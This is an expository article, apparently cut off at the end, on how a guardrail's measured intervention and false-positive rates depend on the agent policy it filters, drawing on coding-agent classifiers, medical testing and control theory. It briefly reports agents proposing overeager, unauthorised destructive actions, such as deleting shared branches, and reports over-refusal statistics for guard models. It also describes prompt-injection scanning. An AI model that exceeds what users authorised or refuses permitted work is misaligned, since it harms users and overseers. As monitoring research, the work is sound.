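# How the measured over-restriction of a guardrail depends on which policy it is filtering

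## What an intervention rate counts and why it moves with the policy

A guardrail is software that checks what an AI agent is about to say or do, then allows, blocks or changes it. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, coding assistants and robots because training does not reliably prevent harmful outputs. Guardrails also make mistakes, including *over-restriction*, which means blocking or changing an output that the safety rules permit. The *safety rules* are whatever standard determines which outputs a guardrail should stop.

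The usual measure for comparing guardrails is the intervention rate, which is the number of blocks divided by the number of opportunities to block. Those opportunities come from the agent's behavior, so the same guardrail has a different rate when it filters a different agent. The difference is sometimes large enough to change which of two guardrails looks stricter.

### A coding agent and the classifier that screens it

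Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on the user's machine. It used to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where a second language model handles approvals instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic) describes how this mode works.

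The *policy* is the rule or model an agent uses to choose what to say or do. Here it is the Claude model that writes the commands. (The term comes from reinforcement learning and doesn't refer to a list of content rules.) A *proposal* is what the policy puts forward before the guardrail decides whether to allow it. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent proposed a command that would have deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The guardrail is a classifier that receives the user's messages and the proposed command, and it should block the command in a case like this.

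Auto mode also has a separate probe that scans files, web pages and command output for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and attaches a warning if it finds any. The probe is an *input-side* guardrail, one that checks only the request or observation, before the policy responds. The command classifier checks the policy's response, plan or action, which makes it an *output-side* guardrail.

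The same division applies to guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write the two tasks as probabilities, with X for the user's text and Y for the verdict. Prompt classification is p(Y | X). Response classification is p(Y | X, R), where R = f(X) is the deployed model f's response, so only the second expression involves f.

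Many of Claude Code's actions never reach the classifier. File reads and text searches skip it because they are on a fixed list of safe tools, and edits inside the project folder skip it too. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier. Two agents could therefore make the same change to the same project file, one with the built-in editor and one with a shell command, and the classifier would check only the second.

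### Interventions, false positives, refusals and lost work

The *intervention rate* is the share of all proposals that the guardrail blocks or changes, rightly or wrongly. It is easy to collect because nobody has to work out which proposals were safe, but for the same reason it is easy to infer too much from it. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by the classifier. It takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks, but the figure alone cannot support that conclusion.

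The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe proposals (or, in tests on requests, of safe requests) that the guardrail blocks. Anthropic measured it at 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff. At that rate, if errors are independent, a session of 26 harmless commands has about a 10% chance of containing at least one denial. Sessions of that length would therefore produce Gusto's number even if no agent there had ever proposed anything dangerous. Gusto's real sessions may be shorter or longer, and some of the denials were presumably correct, but the count alone does not show whether the guardrail was blocking dangerous commands or harmless ones.

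A guardrail's false-positive rate depends as much on the unit of counting as on the labels. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for language-model agents, counts a whole safe run as one false positive if the guardrail intervenes anywhere in it. This per-run rate rises with the number of steps the agent takes. Suppose again that each harmless step has a 0.4% chance of being blocked. An agent that needs ten steps for a task then has a false-positive rate of 3.9% per run, and an agent that needs fifty has a rate of 18%, even though the guardrail treats every step of both alike.

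A third quantity is the policy's own refusals, since the policy may decline a request that no guardrail would have stopped. Anthropic's API distinguishes the two kinds of refusal. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a response ends with a special code when a classifier has intervened, and an earlier version of that page listed the model's own refusals separately, as ordinary text. Users get no answer in either case, and many tests count the two kinds together.

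Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give figures that partly separate a guardrail's blocks from the underlying model's own refusals. They sent 100 benign prompts to Vicuna-7B, an older open language model, and it refused 8 of them with no safeguard in place. With an 8-billion-parameter guard model added, 26 prompts went unanswered. The *marginal over-refusal*, meaning the share of benign requests that the guardrail blocks and the model alone would have answered, is 18%. The guard model's own false-positive rate could be anywhere from 18% to 26%, because it may also have blocked some of the 8 prompts that Vicuna would have refused anyway. The same guard model would have a lower marginal over-refusal if the underlying model refused more of the benign prompts that the guard blocks.

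The last measure is *lost task performance*, the useful work that does not get done because a guardrail is there. It can be much smaller or much larger than the false-positive rate. In auto mode, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so Anthropic estimates that a false positive typically leads to one retry. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports a worse result for a different coding guardrail. Three reviewers classified 300 runs of a guarded coding agent and found that benign work was left undone in 55 of them, mostly because the agent gave up on feasible parts of a task after a block. Some of those blocks were correct, so a count of false positives would miss the harmless work the agent dropped after them.

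In one test of an embodied agent, a language model that controls a physical or simulated body, the guardrail's false-alarm rate accounts for the drop in task completion. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) gave the agent safe instructions, and it completed 61.87% of the tasks without a guardrail. When a guardrail called EMBGuard checked the agent's plans, it raised false alarms on 26.76% of the safe instructions, and completion fell to 45.15%. Completion fell by about 17 points rather than 27 because the agent would have failed some of the blocked tasks anyway. If false alarms occur at random, more than a third of them affect such tasks, and the predicted completion rate is 61.87% multiplied by 0.7324, or 45.3%, close to the measured figure. Adding the camera image to the check reduced false alarms to 18.12%, for which the same calculation predicts 50.7% completion,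 against a measured 50.67%. An agent that completed fewer tasks without a guardrail would therefore lose fewer percentage points at the same false-alarm rate.

### The rate written as an average

Let s stand for a situation, meaning everything on the table at the moment of decision: the user's request, the files the agent has read, the commands it has already run. Let a stand for a proposal. The policy π proposes a in situation s with probability π(a | s). The guardrail blocks or changes that proposal with probability g(s, a), which is simply 0 or 1 if the guardrail follows a fixed rule. Finally, let d(s) be the share of the agent's decisions that take place in situation s. Then

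intervention rate = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) g(s, a).

The intervention rate is the guardrail's decision averaged over the situations the agent reaches and the actions it proposes there. Only g describes the guardrail, while the weights π describe the agent. The weights d depend on the tasks users bring, the agent's earlier choices and the guardrail, since every block puts the agent in a situation it would not otherwise have reached.

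The safety rules sort proposals into safe and unsafe. Write p for the share of unsafe ones. The *true-positive rate* is the share of unsafe proposals that the guardrail stops, and the average splits into two parts:

intervention rate = p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate).

It is tempting to stop here, on the thought that p belongs to the agent and the two rates belong to the guardrail. Textbook treatments of classifiers often proceed that way, as if the two rates were fixed properties like the weight of a machine. They are averages as well. Divide the safe proposals into kinds, let w₁, w₂ and so on be the share of each kind, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the share of each kind that the guardrail blocks. Then

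false-positive rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The f's depend on the guardrail and the w's on the agent. When the agent changes, the false-positive rate stays the same only if the guardrail errs equally often on every kind of safe proposal, or if the new agent's mix of safe proposals happens to give the same average.

True-positive rates also depend on what the guardrail is filtering. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, on two classes of violation. The model flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of safe items. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, it flagged 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of safe items. The guardrail is therefore considerably weaker for agents that mostly face hidden instructions than one would expect from the curated set.

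### Two guardrails that change places

A *near-boundary proposal* is a safe proposal that resembles an unsafe one, which makes it harder to recognise as safe and more likely to be blocked. Two examples come from auto mode's rules, where Anthropic had to write exceptions for safe commands that look like unsafe ones. The classifier should block pushing code straight to a project's main branch because it bypasses review, but pushing to the session's own working branch is fine. Running code from a stranger's repository is risky, but installing a package that the project already lists is routine.

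Suppose guardrail A blocks 0.2% of routine safe proposals and 20% of near-boundary ones, while guardrail B blocks 1% and 5%, respectively. Each guardrail filters three agents that differ only in the share of their safe proposals that lie near the boundary.

| Near-boundary share of safe proposals | False-positive rate of A | False-positive rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40% | 1.04% |
| about 5% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
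| 10% | 2.18% | 1.40% |

For the agent in the top row, the sum is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 20%, or 0.40%, for A and 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5%, or 1.04%, for B. An evaluator using this agent would report that B over-restricts more than twice as much as A. An equally careful evaluator using the agent in the bottom row would find that A over-restricts over 50% more than B. If q is the near-boundary share, the two sums are equal when 0.2 + 19.8q = 1 + 4q, which gives q = 0.8/15.8, or about 5%.

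Neither evaluator has made an error, because which guardrail has the lower false-positive rate depends here on the mix of proposals. If A had blocked less than B on both routine and near-boundary proposals, it would have had the lower rate for every agent's mix. This is one reason to define permissiveness by a guardrail's *allowed set*, which is all the actions it would let through in a given situation, whether or not any policy proposes them. An evaluator who knows the rate for each kind of proposal can also recompute the average for another agent's mix, provided the kinds are narrow enough that the guardrail treats all proposals within each one alike.

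The numbers in the table are invented, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements show how much such rates can change. One of their safeguards was a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations partway through its layers. They set its threshold so that it blocked 1% of 805 general instructions. On 100 benign prompts that a benchmark's designers had matched to harmful ones, 26 went unanswered with the probe and 8 without it, so the probe must have blocked at least 18. Its block rate rose from 1% to at least 18% at the same threshold because the second set of harmless prompts was more similar to harmful ones.

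Their data also suggest that the ranking of two methods can depend on the prompts. They compared the probe with an "aggregator", which queries the model on several copies of a prompt with some characters altered and takes a vote. On the matched prompts, the false-refusal rate was 20% with the aggregator and 26% with the probe. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring over-refusal, it was 31% with the aggregator and 25% with the probe. The confidence intervals overlap on both sets, so chance could account for the switch. Still, anyone who had run only one of the tests would have ranked the methods in the opposite order from the other test.

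### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors encountered this problem before guard models existed. A diagnostic test's *specificity* is the share of healthy people it correctly clears, or one minus the false-positive rate. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that such figures can differ between groups of patients, a phenomenon now called *spectrum effect* or *spectrum bias*.

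Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed the Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer and its precursors, in 1,781 women who had all also undergone a more thorough examination. The false-positive rate was 6% among women who came for routine screening and 40% among women whom a doctor had referred because an earlier smear looked abnormal.

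Part of that gap arose because the people reading the slides knew the patient's history. When pathologists read the slides without it, specificity was 92% for screening and 77% for referrals, a smaller but still large difference. The difference by infection status did not depend on whether readers knew the history. Specificity was 93% among women without human papillomavirus and 76% among women who carried it in both cases. Elie and Coste suggest that the virus changes how cells look, so a carrier without disease is more likely to have a smear that resembles disease. Such a carrier corresponds to a near-boundary proposal in the guardrail setting.

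*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains the mechanism. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar for diabetes, and every measurement has some error. A person just below the cut-off may easily test positive, while a person far from it still gets the right result. The test's error rate therefore depends on how many people are near the cut-off. In the paper's simulations, two populations each had the disease in 20% of their members, but specificity was 95% in one and 99% in the other, a fivefold difference in the false-positive rate, because the second had fewer people near the cut-off.

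Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found this pattern across 6,909 pooled studies of diagnostic tests. The odds that a test would correctly clear a healthy person were about half as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest (an odds ratio of 0.47). A test with a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter would have a specificity of about 81% in the highest. Murad and colleagues offer the spectrum effect as a partial explanation only. Flaws in the reference examination used to decide who is ill could produce some of the same pattern.

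The parallel with guardrails has a limit, in that patients do not react to a test result by promptly submitting another sample. Agents do.

### Three routes from the agent to the rate

A guardrail's measured intervention rate can depend on what share of the agent's proposed actions are unsafe, which safe actions it proposes, and what situations it reaches after a block.

The intervention rate depends first on the share of proposals that are unsafe, as auto mode's figures illustrate. The full pipeline missed 17% of a small set of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, so its true-positive rate there was 83%. Its false-positive rate on staff traffic was 0.4%. At these rates, if one in a thousand of an agent's proposals is unsafe, the intervention rate is 0.48%, and about five blocks in six are mistakes. If one in twenty of another agent's proposals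 is unsafe, the intervention rate is 4.5%, and about one block in twelve is a mistake. The second agent triggers nearly ten times as many blocks, although the guardrail blocks the same share of safe proposals from both agents.

In principle this route doesn't affect the false-positive rate, but in practice it does because of how blocks are labeled. Many evaluators start from a list of benign requests and count any block as false, but an agent can answer a benign request with a bad proposal. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) separates blocks of bad proposals from wrongful blocks. Its system, which is unrelated to *AgentGuard*, learns from past runs which tool calls are normal for an application and blocks the rest. On 40 benign requests to a research assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it wrongly rejected 5. It also flagged 4 others in which the model had invented file names,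 correctly by its own rules. The false-positive rate is 12.5% when counted by proposal and 22.5% when counted by request.

Abaev and colleagues then switched to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. The number of runs that went wrong because of the model's own errors rose from 4 to 24 out of 40 for the research assistant, and from 2 to 13 for an IT support application. If the system flagged all of these, as it had flagged all six earlier ones, an evaluator who labels by request would report a false-positive rate of at least 60% for the research assistant, and almost all of the increase would come from the agent's errors.

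The table of guardrails A and B shows the second route, the mix of safe proposals. This mix varies with agents' habits, such as preferring shell scripts or asking before touching anything that other people share. A guardrail that reads an agent's explanation along with its command may also allow the command from a persuasive agent and block it from a terse one. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's messages before the classifier runs, so that the decision depends on the user's words and the bare commands. This removes one source of difference between agents, but their commands still vary.

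The third route is what happens after a block, when the guardrail and the agent both affect the data. Suppose two agents propose only harmless commands and behave identically through the fiftieth, which the classifier wrongly blocks. One agent finds an acceptable alternative and finishes after 100 proposals with one block, a rate of 1%. The other submits the same command twice more and is blocked both times. Auto mode stops the model after three denials in a row and hands over to the human, so this session ends after 52 proposals with three blocks, a rate of 5.8%.

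When a guardrail is tested on stored proposals, its verdicts cannot affect what the agent proposes next. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, tests one guardrail on both prepared items and live runs. On each prepared item, the guardrail judges a single action and the test ends there. In live runs, the agent receives a short explanation when an action is blocked, then proposes a revised action from the same screen. The live setting is closer to real use, but its rates depend on how well the agent responds to correction.

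These routes will often operate together. An agent with poor judgement about limits probably makes more unsafe proposals and also more safe ones that come close to the limit. Similarly, Murad and colleagues found that higher prevalence went with more false positives among healthy people. So two agents with different intervention rates may differ in more than p.

### Checks that read only a fixed list of requests

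One kind of measurement avoids all of this. Let an input-side guardrail judge a list of prompts that an evaluator has fixed in advance, and let m(x) be the share of prompt x in the list. The rate is then

intervention rate = Σₓ m(x) g(x),

and π does not appear. The share of unsafe items depends on the list, and so does the mix of safe ones. A block leads nowhere, because the next prompt is already waiting. The evaluator need not run an agent at all.

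Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support this. They ran their safeguards on the same 100 plainly harmful prompts with two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The guard model blocked 98% with both, because its only input is the prompt. A probe on the early layers, which they retrained for each model, blocked 21% with Vicuna and 44% with Llama-2. So even when a check runs before the model answers, its intervention rate depends on the model if the check uses the model's internal state.

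Even with a single agent, the result can change a great deal when the guardrail checks the agent's output instead of its instructions. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the instruction and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. Some of the increase may come from the form of the text, since a list of robot movements differs from the conversations Meta built Llama Guard to check. But a different agent could change only the second rate, because the agent writes the plans while the instructions are part of the benchmark.

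When a guardrail judges a fixed list of inputs, its intervention rate doesn't depend on the agent, but it does depend on the list. The same input probe blocked 1% of one set of harmless instructions and at least 18% of another. Once an agent chooses its own inputs, the rate depends on the agent again. Auto mode's probe for planted instructions scans the files the agent opens and the web pages it fetches, so an agent that reads more widely will set it off more often.

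## Permissiveness defined by what a guardrail allows

Control engineers compare the permissiveness of guardrails by their allowed sets. This definition requires neither an agent nor a fixed list of requests.

### The maximally permissive supervisor

The definition comes from a theory of control for factories, communication networks and other systems that move from one event to the next. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) defines a *supervisor* as a function that takes the history of events and returns the set of events that may happen next. A supervisor can only disable events, not cause them, and it can't disable some events, such as a machine breaking down.

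A supervisor can often satisfy the safety rules trivially by disabling every event it can. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the theory therefore also required the supervisor to allow as much as the rules permit. Ramadge and Wonham proved that one best solution exists in their basic setting. If two supervisors each keep the system within the rules, they can be combined into one that permits every sequence of events that either permits. The combined supervisor is also valid, because all these sequences were already acceptable and each original supervisor already accounted for uncontrollable events. Combining all valid supervisors in this way gives the *maximally permissive* one.

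Their example is a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, some for a cat and some for a mouse. The supervisor can lock any door except one, which cannot be locked. The animals must never share a room, and they must always be able to get back to their starting rooms. In the maximally permissive solution, either animal may leave while both are at home. Once the cat leaves, the supervisor locks the mouse in, and the cat can roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor locks the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can return. This solution follows from the maze and the two rules, so it is the same for a restless cat as for one that sleeps all day, although the restless cat would meet far more locked doors.

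The proof assumes that the supervisor sees every event. Wonham and colleagues note that when it sees only some events, there may be no unique maximally permissive supervisor. Suppose an agent may read a confidential file and may send email, but must not send email after reading the file. A guardrail that judges each command without a record of earlier ones can enforce this rule by blocking either all reading of the file or all email. Neither option allows everything the other does, and allowing both commands would let the agent leak the file.

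### The perfect safety filter

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a guardrail that replaces unsafe actions is called a *safety filter* or *shield*. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the least restrictive filter of this kind.

They start from a set of failure states, such as a car touching a wall. The *maximal controlled-invariant safe set*, written Ω*, is the largest set of non-failure states within which some policy can keep the system forever. For example, a car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the wall, it has not crashed yet, but no driver can save it, so its state lies outside Ω*. The *safe action set* in state s is then

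A_safe(s) = {a : every state that can follow a in s lies in Ω*}.

A *perfect filter* φ takes a state s in Ω* and a proposed action, and returns the action to execute. If the proposal is in A_safe(s), the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns an action from A_safe(s).

Oh and colleagues prove that no filter can safely allow actions outside A_safe(s), because any policy that sometimes takes one has some chance of eventually failing. A perfect filter therefore never over-restricts, and its false-positive rate is zero for every policy. Its intervention rate can still take almost any value depending on the policy, since a careful driver never triggers the filter and one who keeps accelerating toward the wall triggers it repeatedly.

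The policy does not appear in these definitions. Ω* depends only on how the car moves and what counts as failure, so engineers can compute the filter once and use it with any policy.

Some authors use similar terms with different meanings. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, call an action permissible if it might still lead to the best possible result, and their shield blocks even safe actions that cannot lead to that result. Judged by the set of actions it allows, such a shield is less permissive than a perfect filter. The three authors also want shields to have "minimal interference", meaning that the backup policy should take over as little as possible. How often it takes over depends on the agent's policy as well as on the shield.

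### Why many pairs of filters have no order

Two guardrails can be compared by the sets of actions they allow. *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (2022) defines one supervisor as less permissive than another if, after every observed history, the second allows everything the first allows. This definition leaves many pairs unranked. For example, if one guardrail blocks only package installations and another blocks only web requests, neither is more permissive.

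The test gets harder to pass as the number of possible actions grows. If two allowed sets are picked at random for one situation with ten possible actions, the chance that one contains the other is about 11%. With two such situations, it is 0.6%. Real guardrails have allowed sets that are far more alike than random ones, but a pair is still unordered if each guardrail allows even one action that the other blocks.

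Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, encountered this with three filters from robotics. All three rely on a backup manoeuvre, such as pulling into a safe pocket beside a corridor. *Model predictive shielding* lets the robot's own policy act if the robot could still switch safely to the backup one control interval later. *Gatekeeper* tries many switching times and lets the policy act if any of them works. Gatekeeper therefore accepts the policy's action in every state where model predictive shielding does. Kim and colleagues could prove only a partial result for the third filter, *Backup CBF*, because gatekeeper may intervene at some boundary states where Backup CBF does not.

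Their comparison also depends partly on the policy, because it compares the states in which each filter leaves a given policy's action unchanged. Gatekeeper simulates that policy several seconds ahead, so it can accept an action from one policy and reject the same action from another that would behave differently afterward. A filter like this has no defined set of allowed single actions until someone specifies the policy.

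### Turning allowed sets into a score

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, turn permissiveness into a number by attaching a penalty ψ(s, a) to blocking action a in state s. A lower total means a more permissive guardrail. In their *static* scheme, the total is

static penalty = Σₛ Σₐ ψ(s, a) g(s, a),

where g(s, a) is again the probability that the guardrail blocks a in s.

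In the running example, a robot moves between four locations and should reach its goal in at most five moves on average. Each blocked move adds 1 to the penalty. The most permissive fixed solution blocks one move in one location, for a penalty of 1. If the limit is raised to sixteen moves, nothing needs blocking and the penalty is 0. A guardrail that blocks one move with 70% probability has a penalty of 0.7.

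The score depends on penalties that someone has to choose. Suppose guardrail C blocks only package installations, while guardrail D blocks web requests and database writes. If each command type carries a penalty of 1, C scores 1 and D scores 2, so C is more permissive. If installations carry a penalty of 5 because developers need them constantly, C scores 5 and D still scores 2, so D is more permissive. Dräger and colleagues say that the penalties should reflect the actions' relative importance, and that the totals mean little except for comparing solutions.

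These penalties weight actions as a reference policy does. Dividing each penalty by the sum of all of them gives shares of proposals that add up to one, like the product d(s)π(a | s) in the formula for the intervention rate. The static penalty, divided by the same sum, is exactly the intervention rate for a stream of proposals with those shares. Giving every action a penalty of 1 therefore amounts to testing the guardrail on a stream that contains every action in every state equally often, which no real agent produces.

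Dräger and colleagues' *dynamic* scheme accounts for how often the system reaches each state. If a guardrail blocks a move in a room that the robot can never enter, the static penalty counts the block and the dynamic penalty ignores it. But how often the robot enters a room depends on its policy. Dräger and colleagues take the worst case, so the reference policy is whichever policy within the allowed sets makes the expected penalty largest.

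Other scores involve a similar choice. Some reinforcement learning researchers measure the volume of the allowed set, which gives equal weight to equal volumes of actions, however useful the actions are. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, describe a filter that simulates the proposed action, draws many random continuations, and overrides the action if none of them is safe. They call a filter *ε-restrictive* if it overrides an action only when a randomly drawn continuation has at most probability ε of being safe. This probability depends on the sampling distribution. If the only safe continuation is a sharp swerve, one distribution might produce it 20% of the time and another 0.1%. A filter that overrides the action could then be ε-restrictive with an ε of 1% under the second distribution but not under the first.

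### Larger allowed sets on the same proposals

If one guardrail's allowed sets contain another's, the two can be compared without weights. Let A₁(s) and A₂(s) be the allowed sets of filters 1 and 2 in situation s, and suppose A₁(s) is contained in A₂(s) for every s. Suppose also that both filters receive the same list of proposals, each with the situation in which it arises. If filter 2 intervenes on a proposal a in situation s, then a is outside A₂(s), and hence outside A₁(s), so filter 1 intervenes too. Filter 2 therefore never intervenes more often than filter 1 on the same list. This also holds when the list contains only safe proposals, so filter 2's false-positive rate is never higher than filter 1's.

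The converse also holds. If A₁(s) is not contained in A₂(s) for some s, then filter 1 allows an action that filter 2 blocks, and filter 2 has the higher intervention rate on a list containing only that action. So filter 2 intervenes no more than filter 1 on every possible list of proposals exactly when A₁(s) is contained in A₂(s) for every s.

### The robot on the ledge

The proof requires both filters to receive the same proposals. When an agent runs freely, each filter changes what happens next, so the order can reverse.

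Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse by a wide corridor or along a narrow ledge that is safe if the robot walks straight. A strict filter never lets the robot onto the ledge. A permissive filter lets it on and blocks only steps that would take it over the edge. The filters allow the same actions everywhere else, including on the ledge itself, so the permissive filter's allowed sets contain the strict filter's.

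This robot's policy chooses the ledge over the corridor and steers badly. Under the strict filter, the robot heads for the ledge and the filter diverts it into the corridor. That is the only intervention in 100 steps, so the intervention rate is 1%. Under the permissive filter, the robot walks onto the ledge, and the filter stops it from stepping over the edge ten times in 100 steps, so the intervention rate is 10%.

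This is consistent with the proof. On the 100 proposals from the permissive run, the strict filter would have intervened eleven times, once at the entrance and ten times on the ledge. On the proposals from the strict run, the permissive filter would never have intervened. The permissive filter intervenes less often on either list, but the two filters' own runs produced different lists.

The false-positive rate ranks the filters correctly here, since the strict filter's one block was a mistake and the permissive filter's ten were correct. But this ranking would also reverse if both filters kept an unnecessarily wide margin on the ledge and the ten blocked steps would have been safe. The permissive filter would then have ten false positives and the strict filter would have one.

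Even two filters with identical allowed sets can have different rates, because the allowed set doesn't determine which action replaces a blocked one. Filters commonly substitute the safe action closest to the proposed one. *FAITH* (2026) points out that minimising the change at each step does not maximise task performance. On the ledge, the closest safe action may keep the robot right beside the edge, where it soon needs another correction. A filter that turned the robot back toward the wall would change its action more, but might then not need to intervene for many steps.

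Kim and colleagues write that a filter intervenes less often if it leaves the policy unchanged in more states, and this held in their simulations. In a corridor with a moving obstacle, the robot's own controller controlled it for 87.5% of the steps under gatekeeper, 55.3% under model predictive shielding and 28.8% under Backup CBF. The robot reached its goal only under gatekeeper, because the other two filters kept sending it back to the safe pocket. The ledge example shows that leaving the policy unchanged in more states does not guarantee fewer interventions for every policy and environment.

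### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Allowed sets do guarantee something about performance over whole trajectories, though not about interventions. The main theorem of Oh and colleagues compares two problems. In one, an agent must maximise its long-run reward using only policies that never fail. In the other, the agent may propose anything, and a perfect filter corrects its proposals.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that Ω* is not empty, and that every run starts inside it. The environment, the rewards and the filter must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. (There are also some technical conditions on the spaces of states and actions.) Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 has three parts:

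1. The system never fails during training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided its usual conditions still hold.
3. If a policy comes within a given margin of the best possible reward under the filter, then the policy and filter together come within the same margin of the best policy that never fails.

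The third part follows from the definition of a perfect filter. Safe proposals pass unchanged and all others become safe actions, so the filter's possible outputs in state s are exactly the actions in A_safe(s). Let r be the immediate reward, V the value of the next state s′, and γ the discount on future rewards. Then

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over a in A_safe(s) of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)],

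where the next state on the left follows from the corrected action φ(s, a). (The proof uses a supremum, in case no single action reaches the maximum.) Choosing the best proposal is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action. This is true in every state, so the two problems have the same optimal value. Oh and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots and approximate filters fit this result.

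The theorem covers policies that are optimal, or nearly optimal, *under the filter*. Other policies can do much worse. Suppose a robot learned without a filter to reach its goal through an area that the filter now forbids. The filter stops it at the boundary, the policy proposes the same move again, and the robot never arrives. A robot trained with the filter could learn to go around. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of this kind of behaviour, in which a policy that doesn't account for the filter keeps triggering it.

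The theorem implies nothing about the intervention rate, even for an optimal policy. The reward depends only on the action that the filter returns, so an agent loses no reward by proposing an unsafe action if the filter replaces it with the best safe one. A robot that tried to step off the ledge with every move could still cross it perfectly if the filter corrected each move, and its intervention rate would be close to 100%.

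We can rank filters whose allowed sets are nested by the same reasoning. If filter 2 allows everything that filter 1 allows, and both keep the system safe, the best policy under filter 2 earns at least as much reward as the best policy under filter 1, because every action available under filter 1 is still available. A robot trained under the more permissive filter can learn to walk straight along the ledge, or it can still take the corridor.

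### What is missing for language models

The theory needs a description of the system's states, a model of what each action leads to, and a precise definition of failure. These requirements are hard to meet even for robots. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing a filter does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, while their simulated robot's observations had at least 40. They used neural networks to approximate the maximal safe set, and so lost the formal guarantee that it was correct. One version of their filter could still guarantee safety, because the robot was known to be safe once it stopped.

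Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the theory to language-model agents. They define a maximal safe set over the agent's internal representation of its recent observations and actions, because the agent never sees the full state of the world. They define failure by outcomes rather than text, so a shopping assistant fails, for example, if the user's bank balance falls below the monthly cost of living. They use reinforcement learning to train a guardrail that estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failure from then on. This gives an approximation of the safe set, but nobody has verified that it matches the true one. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, since an agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause a crash.

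Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, applied similar ideas to small talk, autism therapy at home and conflicts in schools. They state that their framework gives no absolute formal guarantees, because the state of a social interaction is hard to estimate and social norms are hard to turn into testable conditions. Without a verified safe set, an evaluator cannot compute how far a guardrail's allowed set falls short of the ideal one, so people have to judge individual examples instead.

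A guard model still has its own allowed set, the texts it would let through. If it gives each text a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, raising the threshold can only enlarge this set, so the higher setting is more permissive for every agent. Comparing two different guard models is harder. Two texts are enough to show that neither model is more permissive than the other, if each model blocks the text that the other allows. But to show that one model allows everything the other does, an evaluator would generally have to check every possible text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) gives 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of just 20 tokens. In practice, evaluators test a sample. When the guard model checks responses, the sample usually comes from a language model, so how often that model produces each kind of text determines how much weight that kind gets.

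## Reinforcement learning experiments with one safety filter and several policies

In simulated control tasks, researchers can fix a safety filter's allowed sets and train any number of policies to run behind it. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Experiments of this kind since 2022 show that the same filter's effects vary widely between policies. In many of these experiments, however, the policies learned with the filter already in place, so they may differ partly because each adapted to the filter in its own way.

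### Five learning algorithms behind one filter

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to hold a simulated drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They computed one set of provably safe states in advance, and in every experiment they checked whether each action would keep the drone in that set. This conservative check may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

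The experiments used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each, and three ways of intervening. *Action replacement* swaps a rejected action for either a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. *Action projection* swaps a rejected action for the closest safe one. *Action masking* restricts the policy beforehand to choosing only safe actions.

Masking produces no rejected proposals to count, so Krasowski and colleagues list a different quantity as its intervention rate, which compares the average volume of the safe action set during a flight with its volume at the target point. This quantity measures the allowed sets, but it still depends on the policy, because a drone that drifts toward the edge of the safe region spends more time in states with few safe actions. It is not comparable with the rates for replacement and projection, which give the share of steps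 at which the filter changed the action.

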